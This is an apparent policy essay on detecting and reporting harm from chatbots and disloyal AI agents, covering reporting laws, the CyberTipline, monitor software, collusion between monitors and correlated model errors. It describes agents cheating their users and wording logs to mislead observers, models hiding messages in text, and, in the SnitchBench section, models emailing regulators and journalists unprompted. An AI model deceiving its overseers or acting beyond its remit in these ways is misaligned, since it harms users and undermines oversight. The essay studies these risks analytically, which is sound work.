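Another 300 people acted as observers. Each could pay to flag a principal's instruction, and flagging it took away the principal's gain and benefited the charity. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical instructions, and whether the agent was human or AI made no difference. Because principals gave AI agents more unethical instructions, observers flagged instructions to AI more often, enough to cancel the added harm of delegating to AI.

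Observers could cancel the added harm without being any stricter about AI. In an invented example, a mild instruction costs the charity $1 and observers flag 20 per cent of such instructions, while a severe one costs $3 and observers flag 75 per cent. If the charity recovers the full loss whenever observers flag an instruction, it loses 80 cents on average from a mild instruction and 75 cents from a severe one. AI delegation could then push principals from mild to severe instructions without leaving the charity worse off.

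But these observers saw the instruction, and they judged the human who gave it. The AI agents were loyal to principals who were willing to cheat someone else, whereas Ruth's agent cheats the person it is supposed to serve, and nothing she asked it to do would reveal this. If the provider told the agent to favour a partner firm, her daughter will never see that instruction. A flag in the experiment also took effect at once, without having to get past a screener or convince an investigator.

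The result therefore concerns whether people who already suspect misconduct will report it. It suggests that people are about as willing to act against misconduct committed through an AI as through a human, at least in a laboratory and at the price the researchers set. It doesn't show whether Ruth's daughter would become suspicious in the first place.

The closest real counterpart to these observers is an employee of the provider who reads the instruction about the partner firm. Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They conclude that a reporting programme works better if it pays whistleblowers, protects them, lets them stay anonymous, gives them advice and has enough staff and money. Everyone they studied spoke up, so the cases can't show how many colleagues knew and said nothing.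 Ruth's daughter needs anonymity and job protection less, but she would benefit from advice on what counts as a suspicious renewal.

### Who noticed the harm from chatbots

Most of the documented harms involve chatbots that talk to people, not agents that manage their affairs. In several of the best-known cases, the parents came forward after a child had died. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the parents of a 16-year-old boy brought against OpenAI in August 2025, after his suicide. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, mentions a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters.

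These deaths alone don't prove that a chatbot caused them, and a lawsuit may help to settle whether one did. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* objects that courts offer a remedy only after the harm.

Clinicians have noticed other cases while the patient was still alive. JCOTS cites the New York Times, which documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots after asking clinicians who treat people in such crises. It also cites a survey in which 35 per cent of psychologists said patients had used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. The psychologists presumably knew because their patients had told them, which somebody with advanced dementia may not be able to do.

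*GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 25 documented incidents involving older people from public databases and news reports, including financial exploitation through chatbots and medical emergencies that followed AI health advice. In 2025, a cognitively impaired man of 76 died after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone. Someone at home could see a man leave on such a trip, but would have to know about his messages to understand why he was going.

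Some harm will look like an ordinary accident. Fan and colleagues give the example of an older person who asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. If the chatbot explains how without warning him and he falls off the ladder, the doctor who treats his broken hip will record a fall. Fan and colleagues put 500 questions with such hidden risks to ten models from 2025. More than half the time, seven of the models either failed to acknowledge the danger to an older person or went along with the risky plan. Newer models may do better, but a doctor would be no more likely to notice a bad answer.

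Incident collections share a weakness with child protection files. A case enters a collection only after somebody has connected the harm with the AI, so the 25 incidents don't show how common such harm is. They probably also overrepresent dramatic events.

Outsiders learn much more from reading a user's messages than from watching the user type. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that long chatbot use had done them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4 per cent of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10 per cent. A relative who only watched these users type could not have identified the bad replies. The study's rates don't represent ordinary users, because the researchers chose people who reported harm.

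Reading somebody's messages also has drawbacks. Saha and colleagues note research arguing that restrictive parental controls and monitoring undermine young people's autonomy and trust. A boy who knows his parents read his chats may switch to a service they haven't heard of.

### Whom the law obliges to report

In late August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states, and its table listed 16 enacted laws. The table has columns for parental tools, transparency reports, harm detection and other topics, but none for a duty on teachers, doctors or carers to report harm by a chatbot. JCOTS's review of state and federal proposals mentions no such duty either. Existing and proposed reporting duties fall mainly on providers.

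| Measure | Status | Who reports | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Providers of companion chatbots, every year from 2027 | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Virginia's SB 796 | Passed the Senate, carried over to 2027 | Large providers, within 15 days, about known deaths, suicide attempts and severe injuries linked to the chatbot | The Attorney General |
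| Virginia's HB 635 | Carried over to 2027 | Users, if they wish | The provider, which must publish an anonymised list |
| Federal SAFE KIDS Act | Bill | Providers, to parents; anyone else, if they wish | Parents, the provider and the Federal Trade Commission |

According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), California's chatbot law requires providers to state how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. Built In says legislators dropped a requirement to report how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts. The state therefore won't learn how often a chatbot should have referred a user to crisis services but didn't.

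The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Curtis and Schiff, would do more for people around the child. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the provider would have to alert the parent when the child is at imminent risk of suicide or has suffered certain harms through the chatbot. Parents could also see which chatbots the child uses and for how long. Parents, teachers, researchers and others could report incidents to the provider. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would have to open its own reporting channel within 180 days of enactment.

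But nobody outside the company would have to use these channels. The alert also depends on the provider or the chatbot determining that the child is in danger, so a provider that overlooks the harm its product is doing will send no alert. The bill protects employees and contractors from retaliation by the provider if they speak up, which should help with harm that only insiders can see.

The bill would not help Ruth. Like a companion chatbot bill that a California Assembly committee analysed, it covers foreseeable financial harm, but its main protections are for children. It also excludes software that can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose, which might include an agent that only pays bills and renews insurance.

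Other proposals would use AI to report suspected abuse by humans. ITIF, a technology think tank, wants Congress to require platforms to report abuse when their AI companions fill roles like teacher, therapist or nurse. Kira Learning's *AI Companion*, a classroom product, already flags pupils' behaviour to teachers, who may then have to report it under ordinary law. Both could help a child whose father beats him, but neither requires the teacher to report the software.

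Another California bill would have paused a chat after a credible sign of crisis until a human moderator reviewed it, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. A person would then have seen the messages in time to act, but that person would have answered to the operator. Gluck and Fryc list the only bill with such a pause as inactive.

Older reporting duties may cover some AI harm, though they weren't written for it. California Legislature's *AB 653* (2025) restates the state's general rule that mandated reporters must report a child they reasonably suspect is a victim of abuse or neglect. A teacher who learns that a chatbot has urged a pupil to starve herself has no obvious abuser to report, although the teacher may suspect neglect if the parents knew and did nothing. Victoria's reporting duty doesn't depend on who caused an injury, so it could arguably apply if the pupil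 came to physical harm. In both states the report goes to an agency that is used to investigating families and has no obvious way to examine a chatbot.

Ruth's carer might be in a similar position. In a state where she must report suspected financial exploitation, she would probably have to report the empty account to adult protective services, even if she didn't know who took the money. An insurance renewal at 8 per cent above the market price would hardly qualify as suspected exploitation, and she wouldn't know about the unclaimed benefit.

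One of JCOTS's policy options comes closest to a channel for professionals. Under it, Virginia's behavioural health department would collect data from community services boards, the local public mental health agencies, on crises associated with digital harms. The state would get statistics, but no one would necessarily act on a particular patient's case.

Requiring carers and doctors to report disloyal AI agents would be premature, because they would rarely have reason to suspect anything and no agency is ready to receive their reports. A voluntary channel that sorts complaints by provider would cost less and would show whether there is enough to report.

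### Giving observers something to see

The provider could make Ruth's two quieter losses visible by sending a short monthly statement to someone besides Ruth. It might contain entries like these:

- Renewed home insurance with Firm A for $1,080. Other quotes for the same cover were $1,000 and $1,020. Firm A pays us a commission.
- Checked 12 benefits and claimed three. Did not claim the care benefit of $300 a month, because there is no medical certificate on file.
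- Refused one request. Ruth asked to send $900 to a man who had telephoned her.

Her daughter could question the first entry, ask the doctor for a certificate and find out who had telephoned. The second entry matters most, because an ordinary log records only what an agent did, so a benefit claim it never made wouldn't appear there. The statement has to account for every benefit on a fixed list to make the omission visible.

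A disloyal provider could falsify the statement. Auditors checked hospital claims and found that nursing homes had left serious falls out of their reports, and Ruth's daughter needs similar outside records. The list of benefits should come from the public agency that pays them, the comparison prices should come from someone who earns nothing from the sale, and the payments should match Ruth's bank records. Even a false statement is more useful to an investigator than no statement, because it is easier to prove that a written quote was invented than to prove why an agent never looked for one.

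The line about commission follows an existing advertising rule. ITIF notes that American regulators require clear labels on paid search results and sponsored posts, and it wants the same for paid content in chatbot answers. It also thinks that warning labels and disclosures mostly fail to educate users about harm. A general notice that the provider "may receive commission" would probably fail too, but if the daughter sees the commission next to the price and two cheaper quotes, she knows exactly what to ask about.

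Full logs are useful to an investigator even if the family never opens them. The provider should not be able to edit them afterwards, and the investigator should be able to get a copy even if the provider doesn't cooperate. A thousand lines of software output are useless to the daughter, who needs entries in plain words, grouped so that she can find every renewal or every new recipient at once.

Ruth's daughter also needs a right to see the agent's logs. Ruth may be unable to grant it once her dementia is advanced, so the provider could ask her to name someone when she first sets up the agent, as brokers ask clients for a trusted contact. But the daughter may be the thief, as adult children sometimes are, and the logs would show her what Ruth has and when money arrives. Read-only access would stop her from using the agent to pay herself, and sending a copy of the logs to a second person,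 perhaps an independent advocate, would make it harder for either of them to hide anything. People with no relatives need an advocate even more.

The SAFE KIDS bill makes a similar compromise for children. A child would learn in advance that a parent may receive alerts, and the provider could withhold an alert if there was a reasonable basis to think it wasn't in the child's best interest. The bill's list of parental tools doesn't include a way to read the conversations. This protects a teenager's privacy, but her mother may learn that she spent three hours with a chatbot without knowing what it told her.

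Observers could also have some power to stop the agent. Fan and colleagues built an experimental safeguard that lets caregivers write safety rules for a chatbot. A comparable rule for Ruth's agent might hold any payment above $500 to a new recipient until her daughter agrees, much as some American brokers may delay a suspicious payment. This rule would have stopped the theft if the bank, rather than the agent, had enforced it, but it would not have affected the insurance or the benefit.

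None of this helps if nobody reads the monthly statement. People JCOTS interviewed said some parental controls don't work well for parents, who have to manage different settings on many products. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that researchers had proposed safeguards for most of the risks but built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. The monthly statement would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could send families realistic statements for an invented relative, plant an overpriced renewal in some and a missing benefit in others, and record how many people notice and what they do next.

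## Could other software report a disloyal AI agent?

If relatives don't read an AI agent's records, another program could. No law seems to require software to report a disloyal agent, but American online services have long used software to meet their duty to report child sexual abuse material. They report it to the CyberTipline, a hotline that the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. This is probably the longest record of compulsory reporting in which software detects most of the cases.

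### A duty to report, but not to look

Federal law requires a company to report suspected abuse material, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking once it becomes aware of them on its service, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies choose whether to search for them.

The number of reports depends heavily on whether platforms choose to scan. In December 2020 a change in European law stopped them from scanning voluntarily, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent until a temporary exemption let the platforms resume, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The American duty to report applied throughout, but companies had less to report because they had stopped scanning. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so reports may well fall again.

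Widening the duty to report also greatly increased the number of reports. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, added enticement and trafficking to what companies must report. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the higher figure a more realistic picture of how much trafficking happens online. But NCMEC does not say how many of the added reports led police to a trafficked child, and in Western Australia only about one added report in eleven led to a confirmed case.

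Companies use hash matching to find images that someone has already identified. A hash is a short code computed from a file. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before they add its hash to a shared list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. Companies using the list compute the hash of each uploaded file and look for a match. Some kinds of hash change completely if anyone edits the file, while others stay similar when a user crops or resizes the picture.

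Matching works well because the same pictures circulate for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over two decades. But matching can't find new pictures, because their hashes aren't on any list yet, and those pictures matter most to a child whose abuse is still going on. To find them, companies can use a classifier, a model trained on labelled images that scores how closely each new image resembles abuse material. The company sets the score required for a moderator to review the image or for a report to go out.

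A classifier can correctly identify what is in a picture and still be wrong about why somebody took it. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. An observer of an AI agent would have the same difficulty with payments, because a $900 transfer to a stranger could be theft or a deposit on a new boiler.

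### Twenty-one million reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of them, and only about 5,700 came directly from victims. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the industry's reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent a report that year.

NCMEC sends each report on to police, usually abroad, since 77 per cent of the reports concern users outside the United States. In Germany the federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 in 2024. Slightly more than half, 106,353, concerned something criminal under German law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint statement by the BKA, the interior ministry (BMI) and the government's commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM). The share was about the same in 2023. A paper from the German parliament,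 the Bundestag, gives 89,336 criminally relevant reports for that year, and a BKA chart gives a total of 180,287.

Not all of the other half were false alarms. German and American law differ, so a company may accurately report a picture that is legal in Germany. Some criminally relevant reports also gave the police no case. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the BKA as saying that his agency passed cases to the state authorities only about 16,000 times. Several reports can concern one suspect, and some leads go nowhere because the internet provider no longer has a record of who was using an address. He also said that the reports overwhelm his officials, who received nearly four times as many in 2024 as in 2020.

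American police have the same complaint. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the CyberTipline leads to rescues and arrests but falls short of its potential. Ortutay and O'Brien (2024) wrote in *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* that the team found the number of reports was only part of the problem. Many reports lack detail, so officers can't tell which children are in immediate danger.

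Amazon AI Services is an extreme example. In 2025 it sent 1.1 million reports about possible abuse material in data for training AI models, and none identified an offender or a victim. NCMEC lists Amazon among 12 large reporters for which more than half of the reports did not show where the offence had happened. The makers of two widely used chatbots, Character Technologies and X.AI, are also on that list. Naming companies may help, since NCMEC says Amazon and X.AI had improved by early 2026.

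Those 1.1 million reports also distort the statistics. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. Childlight, a research institute, excludes Amazon's reports and compares the remaining total, just over 400,000, with about 4,700 in 2023. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* reports Childlight's caution that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise. Counts of alerts about disloyal agents will have the same problem, because one company can multiply the total by changing a setting.

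NCMEC also uses software to sort the reports it receives. Once its staff have labelled a picture, its systems recognise later copies, so analysts can focus on new ones. In 2025, 52 per cent of the reported images and 72 per cent of the videos were duplicates. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports as urgent, or one in 400. An office that received alerts about AI agents would need to sort them as strictly.

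The comparison with AI agents fails in two ways. Companies report their customers to the CyberTipline, but a company that reported its own disloyal agent would be admitting its own wrongdoing. There is also no list of known disloyal acts to match against. An observer could check a new recipient against accounts that banks have already linked to fraud, but a similar check would not catch an overpriced insurance policy, because it is a genuine policy from a real insurer.

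### What children tell chatbots

A classifier looks for abuse in pictures, but a user may tell a chatbot about it. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives the example of a girl who asks a chatbot for help with her volcano homework. She mentions that her arm is still sore after the previous evening, when her mother's boyfriend lost his temper over her mistakes, but the chatbot helps only with the homework.

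The CyberTipline duty would not cover this, because the boyfriend has done nothing sexual and nothing online. Egal and Taskin asked whether the industry's own safety rules cover it. They examined 17 published lists of harms that developers filter or test for, nine of them from systems in use. The lists contain 174 categories, 144 of them defined clearly enough to classify.

| What the category describes | Number |
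|---|---|
| Something the model must not produce | 104 |
| What the user is trying to do | 25 |
| The user's own condition | 15 |
| Of those 15: harm that the AI system does to the user | 10 |
| Of those 15: harm that another person does to the user | 0 |

Many of the lists include child abuse, but as content to block or as something a user might be planning. One child safety test has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", which covers what the model should not say on the subject. A chatbot may still respond well to something that isn't on any list, and developers may have unpublished rules, but no company has to measure how well its chatbot responds.

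In August 2026, Egal and Taskin wrote five messages in the style of an abused child, sent each to six consumer chatbots, and scored the 30 replies on a four-level scale. No reply reached the top level, which required an open question that didn't suggest an answer, as trained interviewers ask when a child has revealed only part of a story. All six chatbots recognised abuse when the child described what was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret. None did nearly as well when the child mentioned her own injury during homework. When she described violence and then took it back, three of the six accepted the retraction.

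The sample was small, at thirty replies to invented messages, and Egal and Taskin scored the replies themselves, though their independent scores agreed on 24. The pattern is still worrying because research suggests that children usually reveal abuse indirectly and a little at a time, and the chatbots handled disclosures of that kind worst.

A detector that reported every such remark would make the situation worse. Suppose one message in 10,000 reveals abuse, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real disclosures and about 5,000 harmless messages, such as complaints that Dad shouted about a messy room. Under 2 per cent of the flagged messages would be real disclosures.

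Asking the open question that no chatbot asked would help here. If 60 per cent of the abused children answer it with something clearer, and 1 per cent of the others say something that sounds alarming, that leaves about 54 real cases and 50 mistaken ones, and precision rises to about 52 per cent. These numbers are invented, but asking first helps in general because asking a child what happened has little downside, while a mistaken report can send an investigator to the child's home. A child who doesn't answer today may still answer next week.

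Somebody then has to receive the disclosure. Egal and Taskin note that the classifiers they examined can only block, filter or refuse, so correctly detecting a disclosure would only silence the child. If the company alerts her parents, the alert may reach the person who hit her. To detect disclosures at all, the company has to inspect what children write, which conflicts with privacy laws that protect them.

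People who work with such children have mixed views on what a chatbot should do. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 American practitioners, including social workers and therapists, in the summer of 2025. Each practitioner saw two or three invented messages from a young person in trouble, along with two real chatbot replies to each message. In one example, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts. In another, a child who had failed a test asked where to find high bridges, and a chatbot gave locations.

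The practitioners didn't want the chatbot to refuse either. They thought a child who finally asks for help and gets turned away may conclude that there is no point in asking anyone. Most wanted the chatbot to ask a few questions and then help the child reach a trusted adult or a helpline.

They disagreed about whether the chatbot should talk about official reporting. One warned that telling a child that school staff are mandated reporters, though true, would "probably terrify a kid". Another liked a reply because it made clear that child protection services would not be involved. A third thought it was harmful to encourage children to confide only in adults who wouldn't report. Melton and his critics had the same dispute, except that the person deciding whether to talk was the mother instead of the child. Nineteen interviews about single exchanges can't settle it, and the chatbots the interviewees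 judged are now more than a year old.

OpenAI partly addresses this with a feature that lets a user nominate a trusted adult. The company notifies that adult if its system detects a risk of self-harm. A girl could choose an aunt instead of her mother. But somebody must set this up in advance, and as Cha and colleagues describe it, the feature covers self-harm but not violence by a boyfriend.

### A second system that checks the first

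A program that watches an AI agent could read the agent's whole log, so it would have much more evidence than a chatbot that can only pass on what a child types. People can't read logs as fast as agents work, and Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that relying too heavily on human oversight would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

The observer could also collect evidence of its own. At each insurance renewal it could ask several other insurers to quote for the same house, which a busy daughter won't do. It could go through the full list of public benefits every month and flag any that nobody had claimed.

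Kolt calls the use of AI agents to monitor other agents promising but "potentially perilous". One reason is that the observer can fail in the same ways as the agent. It may make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and a disloyal agent might word its records to mislead the observer. Another is that people will trust agents more if they believe something is checking them, so an observer that fails would do more damage than having no observer. Monitoring also only identifies a problem, so a payment will still go through unless the observer can hold it or somebody acts on the observer's report.

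### When the watcher has a price

Economists were studying how agents could monitor other agents long before the agents were software. Kolt quotes Hal Varian's "Monitoring Agents with Other Agents", which observes that people often set agents to watch one another, for example when the authorities reward citizens for turning in criminals. This arrangement makes sense when the observers can see things that the person in charge cannot.

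The two agents might collude. Jean Tirole modelled this danger in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986), where an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the worker is doing. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it, and the worker may pay him to. The owner must therefore give the supervisor enough incentive to hand the proof over.

In a simplified version, hiding the proof is worth G to the worker. A dollar of secret payment is worth only k dollars to the supervisor, with k below 1, because bribes are risky and awkward to arrange. If w is the owner's reward for the proof, the supervisor hands it over when

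w > k × G

The company that owns an observer can be bribed, even though the software itself has no use for a bribe. Suppose a provider makes an extra $100 a year from each of 100,000 customers by steering them to expensive insurance, so that G is $10 million. A separate firm sells those customers an observer for $20 a year each, earning $2 million. If k is 0.5, the firm's silence is worth up to $5 million, more than twice what its customers pay. Instead of offering an outright bribe, the provider could buy the firm, or recommend it to new customers as long as its reports stay mild.

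Silence would cost the provider more if there were several observers, because any one of them could report. If n firms each hold the proof, the provider has to pay all of them and can offer each at most G/n, so a reward above k × G/n breaks the arrangement. With four firms, that threshold falls from $5 million to $1.25 million. A regulator could pay the reward out of the provider's fine, much as some countries pay human whistleblowers.

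Competition authorities already reward cartel members for reporting the cartel. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe how the truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it revealed a cartel to the European Commission. They suggest giving AI agents a similar incentive by waiving the penalty for the first one to reveal a scheme, or adding agents whose only task is to report the others.

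They also explain that collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, stand to gain a lot, and face weak outside monitoring. One agent and one observer that handle the same woman's bills every month fit most of this description. Human institutions rotate their inspectors so that none grows too close to the people they inspect, and a family's software could likewise switch between observers from different firms.

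Programs might also collude without their owners' knowledge. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and research in which language models hid messages inside ordinary text. In another simulation, a strong enough penalty for high prices removed nearly all the collusion. But these experiments studied competitors and coordinating agents, not an agent and its observer. A penalty is harder to apply outside a simulation, because a provider can slightly alter an agent that has a bad record and release it under a new name.

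### When both miss the same thing

Two honest observers can also fail together because they share a blind spot. Suppose that each of them misses a share m of all cases. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss m × m. If they tend to miss the same cases, the overlap is larger. With r for the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The formula gives m² when r is 0 and m when r is 1, so at r = 1 the second observer adds nothing. With m = 0.4, the two observers together miss 16 per cent of cases at r = 0 and 30 per cent at r = 0.6.

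Adding observers helps surprisingly little if their misses are strongly correlated. The table assumes that each observer misses 40 per cent of cases and that the correlation follows the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model in which some cases are hard for every observer.

| Observers | All miss, r = 0 | All miss, r = 0.2 | All miss, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 21% | 30% |
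| 5 | 1% | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2% | 16% |

In the last column, ten observers miss as many cases as two independent ones.

Language models seem to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, compares more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This does not mean that r is 0.6, because r measures how often two models fail on the same question. Models from the same company shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the observer from a rival would help less than one might hope.

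Models may also be too lenient when judging similar models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. Both studies used test questions and models that developers have since replaced, and neither examined whether one agent detects that another is cheating its user. An experimenter could measure r directly by planting overpriced renewals and missed claims in realistic records and counting those that several models overlook.

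The observers can also miss the same things because they read the same document. If the provider leaves a commission out of its log, every program that relies on the log will miss it, however different the programs are. Checking bank records and independent quotes may therefore lower r more than adding a second brand of model would.

The formula also gives some reason to keep human observers. Suppose that a daughter misses 60 per cent of cases, and that her misses are unrelated to the software's. She and a program that misses 40 per cent would both miss 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent. If r is 0.6, two programs that each miss 40 per cent would both miss about 30 per cent. An observer who misses more cases can therefore be the better addition if she notices things the software does not, such as her mother sitting in a cold room.

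### Owner, recipient and false alarms

Who owns the observer program probably matters as much as how well it works, because the owner decides what it looks for and what happens when it finds something.

| Owner | What it can see | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Everything, including its own instructions to the agent | A report would harm its own business |
| The customer's bank | Payments | A stopped payment annoys customers, and the bank may sell insurance too |
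| A firm the family chooses | Whatever the provider lets it read | It may want the provider's recommendation |
| A public agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Each report adds to its work |

The provider's own observer is still useful against thieves and ordinary mistakes, just as platforms report their users, but it is a poor check on the provider. A firm that the family chooses has better incentives, as long as the law gives it access to the records and bars the provider from paying it.

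Who receives the alerts should depend on how many there are. If a million agents each took 100 actions a month and the observer wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a central office would receive 100,000 false alarms a month and would soon be in the BKA's position. But each family would get only about one a year, which most could manage. Alerts should therefore go to the family first, and a central office should receive those that the family can't explain or that show the same pattern across many customers.

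Each alert also needs enough detail to act on. The office could refuse alerts that omitted the agent's provider, the transaction or the evidence, and publish the names of firms that regularly sent such alerts.

Even rare false alarms cost money. If each takes somebody ten minutes to check, at $30 an hour, the 100,000 false alarms cost $500,000 a month. That is 50 cents for each customer, which a provider or the observer's owner could easily pay. If neither pays, the families and the agency do the checking for nothing, and the observer's owner has no reason to reduce the number of false alarms. A fee for each unfounded alert would deter a hesitant teacher from reporting, but it suits software better, because a program doesn't hesitate and its owner can adjust the threshold for an alert. The fee must stay well below what the owner would lose by missing a real case, or the owner will just make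 the observer less sensitive.

Someone wrongly accused by a false alarm may lose much more than ten minutes. The San Francisco father lost an account full of emails and photographs and had no effective way to appeal. If the software wrongly links a carer to a missing payment, she could lose her job, so a person should check the evidence before anyone acts against her.

Responsibility is less clear when the observer misses real harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American law can hold people liable for failing to supervise an agent who harms others, but this makes little sense for a user with dementia. They also describe the argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. That will often be the provider, because users may be unable to spot or correct a defect. A provider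 that had to compensate customers for its agent's disloyalty would at least have a reason to want an observer that works.

### Reporting without being told to

An observer could also write directly to the authorities on its own initiative, as models have done in tests. In May 2025 the developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, in which a model handles the records of an invented drug company and finds evidence that the company is hiding deaths in a clinical trial. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, describes the results when models could send email and were told to "act boldly" in service of their values. The models contacted the government in 78 per cent of runs and the media in 19 per cent. Four models, including Claude Opus 4, contacted the government every time, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in about a quarter of runs.

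Willison repeated the test with three models. Claude Opus 4 wrote to the drug regulator, DeepSeek-R1 wrote to the regulator and to journalists, and o4-mini wrote only to the company's own lawyers and compliance staff. Given the same documents, Claude Opus 4 reported at least 12 deaths and o4-mini reported seven. An investigator who received both emails would have to work out which count was right.

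Willison regards the exercise as play-acting, since the models were following the instruction to be bold. This makes it weak evidence that software would report wrongdoing unprompted. If the behaviour depends on such instructions, it would offer little protection against a disloyal provider, who writes them and is unlikely to tell the agent to follow its conscience. The models date from spring 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

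Even a model that reliably made such reports could be a nuisance or worse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned that this kind of intervention might misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A teacher who reports in good faith has seen the child and can answer an investigator's questions, but a program that reads an inbox has only what people have put there. A scammer could plant a forged invoice to make it accuse an honest carer.

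A better arrangement is to decide in advance whom the observer may contact and on what evidence. The observer could write to two people the user has named, then to the central office if neither answers within a week, and to nobody else. It shouldn't need the provider's permission to send those messages, and the provider shouldn't be able to change the addresses.
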